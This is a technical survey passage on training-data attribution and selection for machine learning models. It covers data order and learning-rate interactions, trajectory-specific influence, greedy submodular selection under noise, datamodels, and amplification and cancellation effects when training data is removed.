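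Changing only the learning rate schedule can reverse which data order is best, as it does in the one-weight model. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this in more than 250 runs. In one group of runs, a model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text trained on about 21 billion more, including a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, the model reached a lower loss on mathematics if the mathematical text started early and was mixed with web text. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematical text for the end worked best. Later examples have fewer steps after them to weaken their effect, but a falling learning rate makes their own steps smaller.

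Two other studies found the same interaction. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted training text from lowest to highest quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling under a constant learning rate, but its advantage shrank under the usual decay. Sorting combined with a gentler decay and an average of the last few saved models scored 1.64% above shuffling on standard benchmarks. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared four runs of a small language model. Adding extra curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate fell gradually along a cosine curve.

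Order can matter even after selection has removed unhelpful data. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, took the data from the successful early part of three easy-to-hard training runs, shuffled it and trained again. Training on the shuffled subsets worked better than training on a random sample of the full data, so selection helped, but keeping the original order worked better still.

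Some effects of training order may fade as models get larger. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same text in random order and in three sorted orders. All the orders led to the same sequence of training phases, and training stability varied less between orders in the larger models.

A difference of a percent or two between training orders is large compared with the effect of one document among millions. If a greedy algorithm tests each candidate in a run with a different order, its ranking of the candidates may mostly reflect the differences in order.

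### The seed, the starting model and the number of steps

The random seed determines both a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares the two in experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up a preference, such as a favourite animal, that those outputs never mention. On average, the teacher's preference raised the student's probability of naming that animal by 2.6 percentage points more when the two models shared initial weights but not data order than in the reverse case. The same kind of training data can therefore have quite different effects on models that differ only in their initial weights.

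A model's earlier training matters too. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models pretrained at a constant learning rate did better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with a decaying one. Broad patterns may be more stable. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the main findings about which kinds of data contribute most at each stage stayed much the same across different initial weights and data orders. But those findings are about large categories of data, and the values of single examples could still vary a good deal.

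The learning-rate schedule can matter more than the amount of data. In *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell to zero reached a lower loss than a model of the same size trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

This creates a problem for greedy selection, because the number of steps and the schedule often change with the number of examples k. Suppose greedy selection has chosen 3 in the one-weight model and 1 is the next candidate. If each example is used once, the weight after training on 3 is 1.5. The average over both orders of 1 and 3 is also 1.5, so adding 1 gains nothing. If every run has exactly two steps, training on 3 alone uses it twice and ends at 2.25, so adding 1 lowers the weight by 0.75, to an average of 1.5. The marginal gain of an example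 therefore includes the effect of giving the other examples more or fewer steps.

### Influence at a particular step

One response is to study what each example did in a single training run. The usual leave-one-out method removes an example from the dataset and measures how the loss changes. It treats the training set as unordered, which is reasonable for simple models trained until they reach a unique solution. But language models are often trained on each example only once, and their training stops well before that point. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore develops a practical way to estimate trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, a measure that Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019.

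Let z be an example used at step s, let θ_T be the final weights, and let θ′_T be the final weights if z is missing from step s but everything else about the run stays the same. The influence of z on a test example is

loss(θ′_T) − loss(θ_T),

so a positive number means that z helped. In the one-weight run on 1 and then 3, skipping 1 changes the final weight from 1.75 to 1.5, while skipping 3 changes it to 0.5. The step on 1 had originally moved the weight by 0.5, but the next step halved that effect to 0.25.

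Computing this exactly takes a new training run for every example. Wang and colleagues instead use the first-order estimate

η_s · g_test · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] · g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z at step s, g_test is the gradient of the test loss at the end, and η is the learning rate. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor in the square brackets shows how one later step shrinks or redirects the effect of z, just as the second step halved the effect of example 1. Wang and colleagues combine everything except g_test into one vector for each training example, which they call its data value embedding. They compute these vectors backwards from the last step, using approximate Hessians and compressed gradients. The influence of a training example on any new test example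 is then a single dot product.

In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, these estimates correlated strongly with the results of actual retraining, while scores from influence functions correlated very weakly. An influence function uses only the final model, so it gives identical examples the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. The new method can score them differently. It also shows that an early document loses influence when many similar documents follow it, because the model learns the same things again from them.

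Wang and colleagues used the method on Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of a large text collection. Examples had high influence briefly at the start of training, low influence for a long stretch in the middle, and steadily rising influence towards the end. Gradients are large at first and shrink quickly, so later training erases less of the early examples' effect. Late examples have more influence than middle ones because fewer steps follow to dilute their effect.

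These scores are divided by the learning rate, so a batch near the end can score highly and still barely change the model if the learning rate is close to zero. This fits the Llama 3 result. In a separate test that gave the finding practical support, choosing good batches only in the early and late periods improved the model nearly as much as choosing them throughout, and choosing them only in the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement. The main weakness is that the formula assumes a simpler optimizer than most language models use.

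Trajectory-specific influence describes the effect of one example in one completed run, with every other example in place. But the greedy algorithm needs the values of many subsets, most of which no one has trained a model on.

### Averaging over orders and seeds

The most direct way to get a set function is to fix the rest of the recipe and average over the random parts:

F(S) = the average of φ(θ) over all orders of S and all random seeds.

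The recipe must include the starting model and a rule for how the number of steps and the schedule depend on the size of S. F then has one value for each subset. In the one-weight model, with each example used once, F({1, 3}) = (1.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1.5.

Averaging over orders takes a lot of computation, since ten examples already have more than 3.6 million orders and even a sample of them requires repeated training. The developer also gives up the choice of order, and an order that ends at 1.75 may be available.

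The third drawback is that developers usually release one model, while F describes the average of many. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the data. It finds training examples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. An example that makes half of all runs much better and the other half much worse could leave F unchanged.

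An alternative that takes less compute is to shuffle the whole pool once, fix the seed, and train on every subset in that shuffled order. This also produces a set function, but its values may depend heavily on the shuffle. Research on influence often relies on such a single run. *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of influence functions, lists its use of a single seed as a limitation because influence scores are known to vary with the randomness of training.

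Neither method by itself gives the set function diminishing returns. Suppose the pool contains two different examples, both with the value 3, and the model answers a question correctly only if its weight is at least 2. Training on either example alone brings the weight to 1.5, which gives a wrong answer, while training on both brings it to 2.25, which gives a correct one. Adding the first example therefore gains 0, and adding the second gains 1. Averaging over orders doesn't change this, because both orders end at the same weight.

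Averaging over coin flips preserves diminishing returns for cascades because every outcome already has them. With random thresholds, individual outcomes can violate diminishing returns, but the violations cancel exactly in the average. Neither is guaranteed for training. A definition and a theorem that needs it can have increasing returns in every order and with every seed, in which case the average has increasing returns too.

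### Counting repetitions

A set either contains an example or does not, so it cannot record that a model trained on the example four times. A multiset can, because it gives each example a count. If x is a list of these counts, diminishing returns means that

f(x + one more use of v) − f(x) ≥ f(y + one more use of v) − f(y)

whenever no count in x is larger than the same count in y. The greedy guarantee then carries over easily. One treats each possible use of an example as a separate element, so that f becomes an ordinary submodular set function. If f is also monotone and never negative, the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best value for a fixed total number of uses.

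The term "submodular on the integer lattice" often refers to a weaker condition:

f(x) + f(y) ≥ f(max(x, y)) + f(min(x, y)),

where the maximum and minimum are taken count by count. For sets the two conditions are equivalent, but for multisets they are not. If the pool has only one example, every function meets the weaker condition, including one whose value is the square of the number of repetitions and whose returns therefore increase.

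Repeating a training example can have diminishing or increasing returns. In the one-weight model, repeated use of 3 moves the weight by 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, so the returns diminish. But if only a weight of at least 2 counts as success, the second use is worth more than the first. A multiset also doesn't record order. Training on 1, 3, 3 ends at 2.375 and training on 3, 3, 1 ends at 1.625, so averaging over orders is still necessary.

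### Diminishing returns over sequences

Another approach keeps the order and defines diminishing returns over sequences. Streeter and Golovin (2008), in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, study schedules of actions that each have a duration. They require that an action never adds more value at the end of a schedule than it would have added at an earlier point in that schedule. They also require that adding actions before or after a schedule never lowers its value.

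Their example is a randomized program that may or may not solve a problem on a given run, so running it again can help. If each run succeeds with probability 1/2, the first three runs add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the chance of a solution. A greedy algorithm that always appends the action with the largest gain per unit of time reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the value of the best schedule of the same length. Averages of such functions keep both properties, so the guarantee also covers average performance over many problems.

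Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian (2010), in *Maximizing Sequence-Submodular Functions and its Application to Online Advertising*, prove a similar result for sequences of a fixed length T. They assume that if deleting items from a sequence B leaves a sequence A, then B is worth at least as much as A, and appending new items to B gains no more than appending them to A. The proof appends O, the best sequence of length T, to H, the greedy sequence so far. Diminishing returns imply that some item of O, appended directly to H, would provide at least 1/T of the resulting gain. The combined sequence is worth at least as much as O, because deleting H from it leaves O. Each greedy pick therefore closes at least 1/T of the gap between the values of H and O, as in the theorem for sets. If each pick gets only a fraction α of the largest available gain, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e^α.

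Applied to training, this algorithm would repeatedly train the current model on whichever example helps most. This has the advantage of not restarting training for every candidate subset. But training can violate both conditions. In the one-weight model with a higher weight as the goal, training on 1 after 3 lowers the weight from 1.5 to 1.25. Training on 3 again would have gained 0.75 before that step but gains 0.875 after it, because the step on 1 partly undid the first step on 3. The conditions also exclude cases where one example prepares the model for another, which are among the main reasons to care about order.

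Weaker results cover some of these cases. Alaei and colleagues discuss functions that give extra value when certain pairs of items appear in a particular order. These functions do not have diminishing returns, and their known guarantees are worse than 1 − 1/e and depend on the length of the sequence and on how many such pairs an item belongs to. *Robust Sequence Submodular Maximization* (2020) proves guarantees for functions that meet the sequence conditions only approximately. Applying these guarantees to training would require measuring how badly it violates the conditions.

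### Choosing as results come in

A selector may also learn something after each choice. A developer could buy one data source, inspect its quality, and then decide what to buy next. The solution is then a policy, a rule that picks the next item based on the results so far.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend diminishing returns to this situation. Each item has a hidden state, which the selector sees only after choosing the item, and the selector knows the probabilities of the possible states. Let Δ(v | ψ) be the expected gain from v given the observations ψ. The objective is adaptive submodular if

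Δ(v | ψ) ≥ Δ(v | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more. If expected gains are also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of picks. Golovin and Krause show that this covers a version of influence maximization in which the marketer sees whom each early adopter wins over before choosing the next one.

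Adaptive submodularity can fail even when the items' values don't interact. Suppose that two data sources from the same supplier are either both good or both bad, with equal probability, and that each good source adds 1 to the value. Before any purchase, the second source has an expected gain of 0.5. If the first turns out to be good, the expected gain of the second rises to 1, because buying the first revealed the quality of both. Golovin and Krause prove that without adaptive submodularity, even problems with additive values can be extremely hard to approximate.

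Adaptive submodularity does not account for order either. Its objective depends on which items the policy chose and on their hidden states, not on the sequence of choices. Golovin and Krause note that it does not directly cover problems where choosing an item changes those states, and training on one example can change the effect of the next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines a harder case, where the learner's behaviour affects what data it receives later. Removing one example then changes the later examples as well as their effects, so there is no fixed pool to choose a subset from.

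## Estimating what one more example would do

Fixing the training recipe and averaging over orders and seeds gives each subset S a single value, F(S). At each pick, the greedy algorithm must find the candidate with the largest marginal gain. Simulation can estimate these gains for cascades with little computation and no systematic error. Retraining a model also has no systematic error, but it takes far too much computation, and the estimates that need little computation have errors that averaging does not remove.

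### Counting training runs

With n candidates, the first pick takes n evaluations, the second n − 1, and so on. The total for k picks is

n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) = nk − k(k − 1)/2.

Choosing 100 examples from 10,000 therefore takes 995,050 training runs, even with one run per evaluation. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained about 40,000 small image classifiers a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that speed the greedy algorithm would need about 25 days. A single training run for a large language model can take longer than that.

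Lazy evaluation, which Leskovec and colleagues introduced for the network problem under the name CELF, avoids many of these evaluations. After the first pick, the algorithm sorts the remaining candidates by their old gains and re-evaluates only the top one. If its new gain is at least as large as every other candidate's old gain, the algorithm picks it. Otherwise the algorithm moves it down the list and tries the next candidate. In the best case, 100 picks from 10,000 candidates take 10,099 evaluations. Kempe and colleagues note that lazy evaluation doesn't improve the worst case.

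Lazy evaluation can validly skip a candidate only if the candidate's gain cannot have risen since it was last computed, which submodularity guarantees. Suppose documents A, B and C have gains of 5, 3 and 1. Lazy evaluation picks A, finds that B's gain has fallen to 2, and picks B without rechecking C, whose old gain is lower. But if A defines the notation for a theorem in C, C's gain may have risen to 4. The greedy algorithm would then pick C instead of B, and the mistake can't be detected from the output of lazy evaluation.

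### Noise between training runs

Suppose that models trained on the same data with different seeds have test scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. To measure a candidate's gain, we train m models with it and m without it, then compare the averages. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 · √(2/m) points.

Shrinking this margin to 0.1 point takes about 770 runs per arm, and the effect of one example among thousands may well be smaller than 0.1 point. With 770 runs per evaluation, the time required rises from 25 days to 52 years.

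Choosing the best of many candidates makes the problem worse. If none of the 10,000 candidates had any effect and each got one run, the highest score would still be nearly 4 points above the average, and the greedy algorithm would pick that candidate. Noise also interferes with lazy evaluation, because a good candidate whose first score is low by chance may never get a second run. Using the same seed for both arms helps only if their results stay correlated, and it measures the gain for that seed alone.

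Simulated cascades are noisy too, but each simulation only follows links through a network, so running thousands of them is practical. One batch of simulations can even be used to evaluate every candidate. Kempe and colleagues describe a method by Borgs and colleagues that repeatedly picks a random person and traces live links backwards to find everyone who could have reached that person. It then greedily chooses k people who together appear in as many of these sets as possible. For a fixed accuracy, the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the network.

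### Deriving the influence function

An influence function avoids retraining by estimating what would happen if an example received a very small weight. Let R(θ) be the average loss on N training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it. Adding a new example z with weight ε changes the training objective to R(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ), where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z.

1. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

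2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + g_z = 0, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂ and g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_z.

3. By the chain rule, the target function φ changes at the rate −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹g_z.

4. Each original example has weight 1/N, so adding z in full means setting ε = 1/N. If φ keeps changing at the same rate, its total change is about −(1/N) · ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹g_z.

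For removal, the sign flips. For a group S, the sum of the members' gradients replaces g_z:

−(1/N) · ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹ Σ g_z.

This equals the sum of the members' separate estimates, so the estimate is additive. Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation, not from retraining itself. The formula evaluates every gradient and the Hessian at the original model, so it leaves out how adding one example changes the effect of the next.

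A model with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of the training examples, which minimizes the squared error. The model has trained on ten examples with the value 0, and each candidate has the value 11.

| Candidates added | Weight after retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 11.0 |

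The real returns diminish, and the tenth candidate adds only 0.29. The influence function assigns it 1.1, the same as the first.

Because the estimate is additive, running the greedy algorithm on a single set of influence scores is the same as top-k selection. To capture overlap, a selector must recompute the scores as the set grows. *Model-specific Data Subsampling with Influence Functions* (Raj, Mackey and colleagues, 2020) does this by retraining after each batch of picks and scoring the remaining candidates with the new model. With one pick per batch, 100 picks take about 100 training runs instead of 995,050.

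They prove, under smoothness conditions, that the error from adding m examples to M existing ones is of the order of (m/(M + m))². The effect is typically of the order of m/(M + m), so the relative error is small only when the batch is small compared with the existing set. In the single-weight model, the estimate for one candidate is 10% too high because there are only ten existing examples. A greedy algorithm that starts from an empty set has no trained model from which to compute the first scores. Raj and colleagues start from an existing subset and prove that their method beats random selection when influences vary enough, but they do not prove that it reaches any fraction of the best possible result.

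The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where H is invertible. Neural networks often meet neither condition, so researchers replace H with an invertible approximation.

### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Ilyas and colleagues built linear datamodels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set and recorded each network's margin on each test image, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For each test image they then fitted the formula

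predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the training images i in the subset,

with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients θᵢ to zero.

This uses training runs much more efficiently than testing candidates one at a time. Each training image is in about half of the subsets, so we can estimate its effect by comparing about 150,000 runs with it to about 150,000 without it. If outputs had a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the 95% margin of error on that comparison would be about 0.007 points. We can use the same runs to estimate effects on every test image.

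*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without the penalty, a datamodel's best coefficient for an example is the example's average effect over random subsets. But the greedy algorithm needs the example's effect on one particular set, which the algorithm has chosen because that set is unusual.

The linear datamodeling score extends this kind of test to any method that assigns each training example a score for a given target. The tester trains models on random subsets of a fixed size and predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many targets.

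A high score does not show that the real effects are additive. In the first coverage example, coefficients of 3 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C predict the value of every pair exactly.

| Subset | Facts covered | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 8 |

These coefficients get a perfect linear datamodeling score on pairs but are wrong for every other size. An exact fit is easy here because there are as many coefficients as pairs. Ilyas and colleagues had far more subsets than coefficients, but their subsets also had a fixed size, and they found that datamodels fitted at different sizes were better at predicting different kinds of change. Hu and colleagues question the score for a related reason, which is that it rewards additive prediction, while the most influential sets may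 owe their effect to interactions.

### How well additive predictions match retraining

In early tests, additive predictions ranked groups well but were often wrong about the size of their effects. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They filled many of the groups with similar examples to strain the approximation. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing the groups was still between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a large factor. Part of the correlation may come from the wide range of group sizes, since larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects.

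For neural networks, Ilyas and colleagues compared their datamodels' predictions with the average output of 100 networks trained on each new random subset. The correlation was above 0.99. When they instead removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, the correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. These correlations pool many test images, so they partly reflect stable differences between those images, but the linear relation also appeared within each test image that Ilyas and colleagues plotted.

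Saunshi and colleagues measured the fit one test example at a time. They proved that the squared error of the best linear datamodel equals the total weight of all interactions among two or more training examples. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, they estimated this error at less than 10% of the output's mean square. But the mean square includes the square of the average output, so an example that every network classifies confidently can get a low relative error even if the datamodel explains little of the variation between subsets. This may be one reason the fit looked worse for examples near the boundary between classes, where the average margin is close to zero.

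Additivity also depends on the target function. Saunshi and colleagues consider a model that answers a question correctly only if its training set includes more than half of a group of related examples. Removing one of these examples usually changes nothing, but removing many makes the model fail, and the joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. If the probability of a correct answer instead rises along a logistic curve, its log-odds are exactly additive. A good additive fit to margins, which resemble log-odds, therefore does not imply a good fit to accuracy.

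*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects each example's score but still adds the scores to predict the effect of removing several examples. Influence functions treat the Hessian as fixed, but removing even one example can noticeably change it when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The rescaled method therefore computes each example's score with the Hessian that remains after that example is removed. In logistic regression, this means dividing the influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on that example.

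In tests on image, email and audio data, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled predictions were close to the actual effects in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually gave predictions that were too small. Their theoretical explanation assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which is not true of near-duplicates. In the single-weight model, the matching correction for an addition divides the influence estimate by 1 + h. With h = 0.1, it correctly predicts an effect of 1 for one candidate, but it predicts 10 for ten such candidates, when the true effect is 5.5.

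A Newton step is more accurate than an influence function because it recomputes the Hessian for the whole group, but it is not additive and needs a new calculation for each group. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the errors of both methods for logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs. When a random group of k examples is removed from n examples with d features, the Newton step's average error is on the order of kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k). With 1,000 features and 10 removed examples, that factor is about 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

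But selection algorithms do not choose groups at random. For the worst possible group, the Newton step's error has an extra term of order k²/n², and its clear advantage over the influence function disappears once k exceeds d. Nearly all of these tests also measured removals, so they are only indirect evidence about the gains a greedy algorithm uses when adding data. For additions, Heo and colleagues estimate pairwise interactions as well.

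### Greedy selection with inexact values

Estimation errors do little harm if they are small relative to the marginal gains. Suppose the function is monotone and submodular and every estimated gain is within 10% of the true gain. Each greedy pick then has at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the largest available gain. As with sequences, if every pick has at least a fraction α of the largest gain, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e^α of the best value, which is about 56% here.

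Errors of the same relative size in the values of whole sets are much more harmful, because a gain is a small difference between two large values. Horel and Singer (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, assume that the measured value of every set is within a factor of 1 ± ε of a monotone submodular function. If ε = δ/k for some δ below 1, the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ of the best measured value. Their theorem also contains a more exact formula, which gives these guarantees for a budget of 100 examples:

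| Largest error in any set's value | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| none | 63% |
| 0.01% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 54% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% |

An example adapted from Horel and Singer shows how a 1% error can make the greedy algorithm choose badly. The algorithm must choose 1,000 documents from a pool that contains 10 worth 10 points each, thousands worth 1 point each and thousands worth 0.01 point each. The value of a set is the sum of its documents' values. The algorithm first takes the ten best, for a total of 100 points. Suppose that the measured value of any set containing all ten leaves out the first 1-point document, an error of less than 1%. Every 1-point document then appears to add nothing, so the algorithm fills its other 990 places with documents worth 0.01 point. It finishes with about 110 points, while the best set has 1,090.

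Other algorithms have the same problem. Horel and Singer prove that if the errors can be slightly larger than 1/√n, no algorithm that evaluates a polynomial number of sets can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value. For a pool of n = 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 1%, although the theorem describes what happens as n grows. But a guarantee is possible when gains cannot shrink much. If every example always keeps at least 80% of the gain it has alone, and measurements are within 5%, top-k selection reaches at least 65% of the best value.

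These impossibility results rule out a guarantee based only on the average accuracy of the estimates. They do not show that selection with influence functions must perform badly, because they allow the worst possible pattern of errors.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Seed noise is new in each run, so averaging over runs removes it, as it does for simulated cascades. With persistent noise, evaluating the same set again gives the same wrong value. Fixing one seed and one shuffle for the whole pool turns seed noise into persistent noise. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) shows that the ordinary greedy algorithm can fail under persistent noise even when the errors are random and independent across sets.

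When the errors are independent, smoothing recovers a guarantee close to 1 − 1/e. The algorithm for large budgets measures a candidate's value with the current set plus each possible subset of a small reserved group, then averages the results. Each of these sets has its own error, so the errors largely cancel. For training data, the method is mainly of theoretical interest. With the constants in the proof, a pool of 10,000 examples would need a reserved group of more than 70, which has more than 10²¹ subsets to average over.

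Hassidim and Singer extend the result to errors that are correlated between sets with nearly the same members, but errors must still be independent between sets that differ more. Influence functions do not meet this condition, because an estimate that omits an interaction between two examples has related errors on every set that contains both, however different those sets are otherwise.

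## Removing data and adding data behave in opposite ways

The greedy algorithm with the 63% guarantee adds elements, but much of the work on influential training data is about what to remove. Suppose two documents state the same fact. Once the first is in the training set, adding the second gains nothing. If both are already in the set, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both removes the fact. With this redundancy, adding has diminishing returns and removing has increasing returns.

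### Why the direction flips

Let N be the full training set and f(S) the value of training on a subset S. The loss from removing S is

L(S) = f(N) − f(N∖S),

where N∖S is the data that remain. If f is submodular, then L is supermodular. To prove this, take two sets S ⊆ T and an example v outside T.

1. Removing v after S adds L(S ∪ {v}) − L(S) = f(N∖S) − f(N∖(S ∪ {v})) to the loss. This is the marginal gain that v would have if it joined the data left after removing both S and v.

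2. In the same way, removing v after T adds the marginal gain that v would have if it joined the data left after removing both T and v.

3. Less data is left after removing T than after removing S. Because f is submodular, v has at least as large a marginal gain when it joins the smaller set. So L(T ∪ {v}) − L(T) ≥ L(S ∪ {v}) − L(S), which is the definition of supermodularity.

Each removal leaves fewer substitutes for the examples that remain. The proof also works with the inequalities reversed, so if f is supermodular, L is submodular. For example, if a model needs both a definition and a theorem, removing either one does as much damage as removing both.

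The greedy guarantee for adding redundant data therefore does not apply to removing it. Suppose a pool contains two identical documents that state the same 100 facts, and many other documents that each state one fact found nowhere else. The task is to remove two documents and lose as many facts as possible. Removing only one of the identical documents loses nothing, so the greedy algorithm removes two of the others and loses two facts, while removing the identical pair would have lost 100. If the identical documents state enough facts, the greedy result can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

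A better algorithm may not help much. If every fact appears in exactly two documents, we can draw each document as a point and each fact as a link between the two documents that contain it. The best k documents to remove are then the k points with the most links among them. Finding them is the densest k-subgraph problem, and no known efficient algorithm has a constant-factor guarantee.

### Dropping data to overturn a conclusion

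Economists have a practical reason to look for influential sets to remove, because a finding that depends on a handful of observations may not hold elsewhere. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, define the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change in a chosen quantity that dropping at most a fraction α of the data can cause. They approximate it in three steps:

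1. Fit the model once and compute an influence score for each observation, using the first-order estimate from the previous section.
2. Sort the scores and drop the observations that push the result furthest in the chosen direction, up to the fraction α.
3. Fit the model again without them.

The sum of the scores approximates the effect of dropping a particular set, and refitting the model without that set gives the exact effect. The worst-case effect must be at least as large, so the method can prove that a conclusion is fragile but not that it is robust.

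One example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Dropping one household changed the estimate to +$0.40. Dropping 15 changed it to a statistically significant +$7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

A larger sample does not necessarily solve this problem. Standard errors shrink towards zero as a sample grows, but the change in an estimate from dropping a fixed fraction of the data usually does not. If an effect is small compared with the noise in the data, dropping 1% can reverse it even in a very large sample. Sensitivity varied widely between the studies that Broderick and colleagues checked, and some results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

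Their method applies top-k selection to removal. They prove bounds on its error and on the effect itself, and the error bound falls faster as α shrinks. However, they do not expect the constants in these bounds to be useful in practice.

### The missing leverage factor

Hu and colleagues study the same task for any target function, looking for the set of at most k training examples whose removal raises the function most. They show that scoring each example once can fail even in ordinary linear regression, where the effect of any removal has an exact formula. One cause is an error in the individual scores. The exact effect of removing a single example is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Rescaled influence functions use the same correction. Suppose one example has an influence estimate of 1 and a leverage of 0.1, while another has an estimate of 0.8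 and a leverage of 0.5. The true effects are 1.11 and 1.6, so the influence function ranks them in the wrong order.

For any two examples with different leverage, Hu and colleagues construct labels and a test point for which the influence function misses the most influential example. In linear regression, computing the exact individual effects fixes this error and takes little extra work. But adding these effects can still give the wrong answer for a group, because of what Hu and colleagues call amplification and cancellation.

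### Amplification

Amplification means that a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. The clearest case is a set of identical examples. If a training set contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, then

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one copy) = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

With h = 0.3 and three copies, the ratio is 2.1/0.1 = 21, whereas adding the separate effects gives 3. The ratio has no upper limit, because its denominator approaches zero as the copies' total leverage, ch, approaches 1.

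We can check the formula on a line through the origin, y = bx, fitted to six points: three copies of (3, 3), plus (1, 4), (1, −3) and (1, −4). The least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². With all six points, the slope is 24/30 = 0.8, and each copy of (3, 3) has leverage 9/30 = 0.3.

| Copies of (3, 3) in the data | Slope | Rise in slope from the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | |
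| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

Each added copy raises the slope by less than the one before (reading down the table), and each removal lowers it by more than the one before (reading up). The total fall of 1.8 is 21 times the fall from the first removal (0.086 before rounding). The three individual effects add up to a predicted fall of only 0.26, and the influence estimates add up to 0.18.

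The effects grow because each removal increases the leverage of the remaining copies, from 0.3 to 0.43 after the first removal and to 0.75 after the second. The first removal has little effect because the two remaining copies keep the line in nearly the same place.

### Cancellation

Cancellation means that removing a group of examples has less effect than removing only some of them. It can happen because removing one example can reverse the effect of removing another. Suppose we fit a line with an intercept to the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (9, 9), and want to remove the two points that would lower its slope the most.

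| Points removed | Slope |
|---|---|
| none | 0.98 |
| (2, 0) | 0.93 |
| (9, 9) | −0.50 |
| (9, 9) and (2, 0) | 0.00 |
| (9, 9) and (0, 1) | −1.00 |

Only (9, 9) and (2, 0) lower the slope when removed individually, so a method that scores each point once removes both. But removing both lowers the slope less than removing (9, 9) alone. While (9, 9) is in the data, the average x is 3, so (2, 0) lies to the left of the average and below the line, and it tilts the line upwards. Without (9, 9), the average x is 1, so (2, 0) lies to the right of the average. It is still below the line, so it now tilts the line downwards, and removing it raises the slope.

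In terms of the earlier proof, the loss in slope from removing (2, 0) falls from 0.05 to −0.5 once (9, 9) is gone. The loss is therefore not supermodular, so the slope is not a submodular function of the data, and the premise of diminishing returns fails even in a regression with four points.

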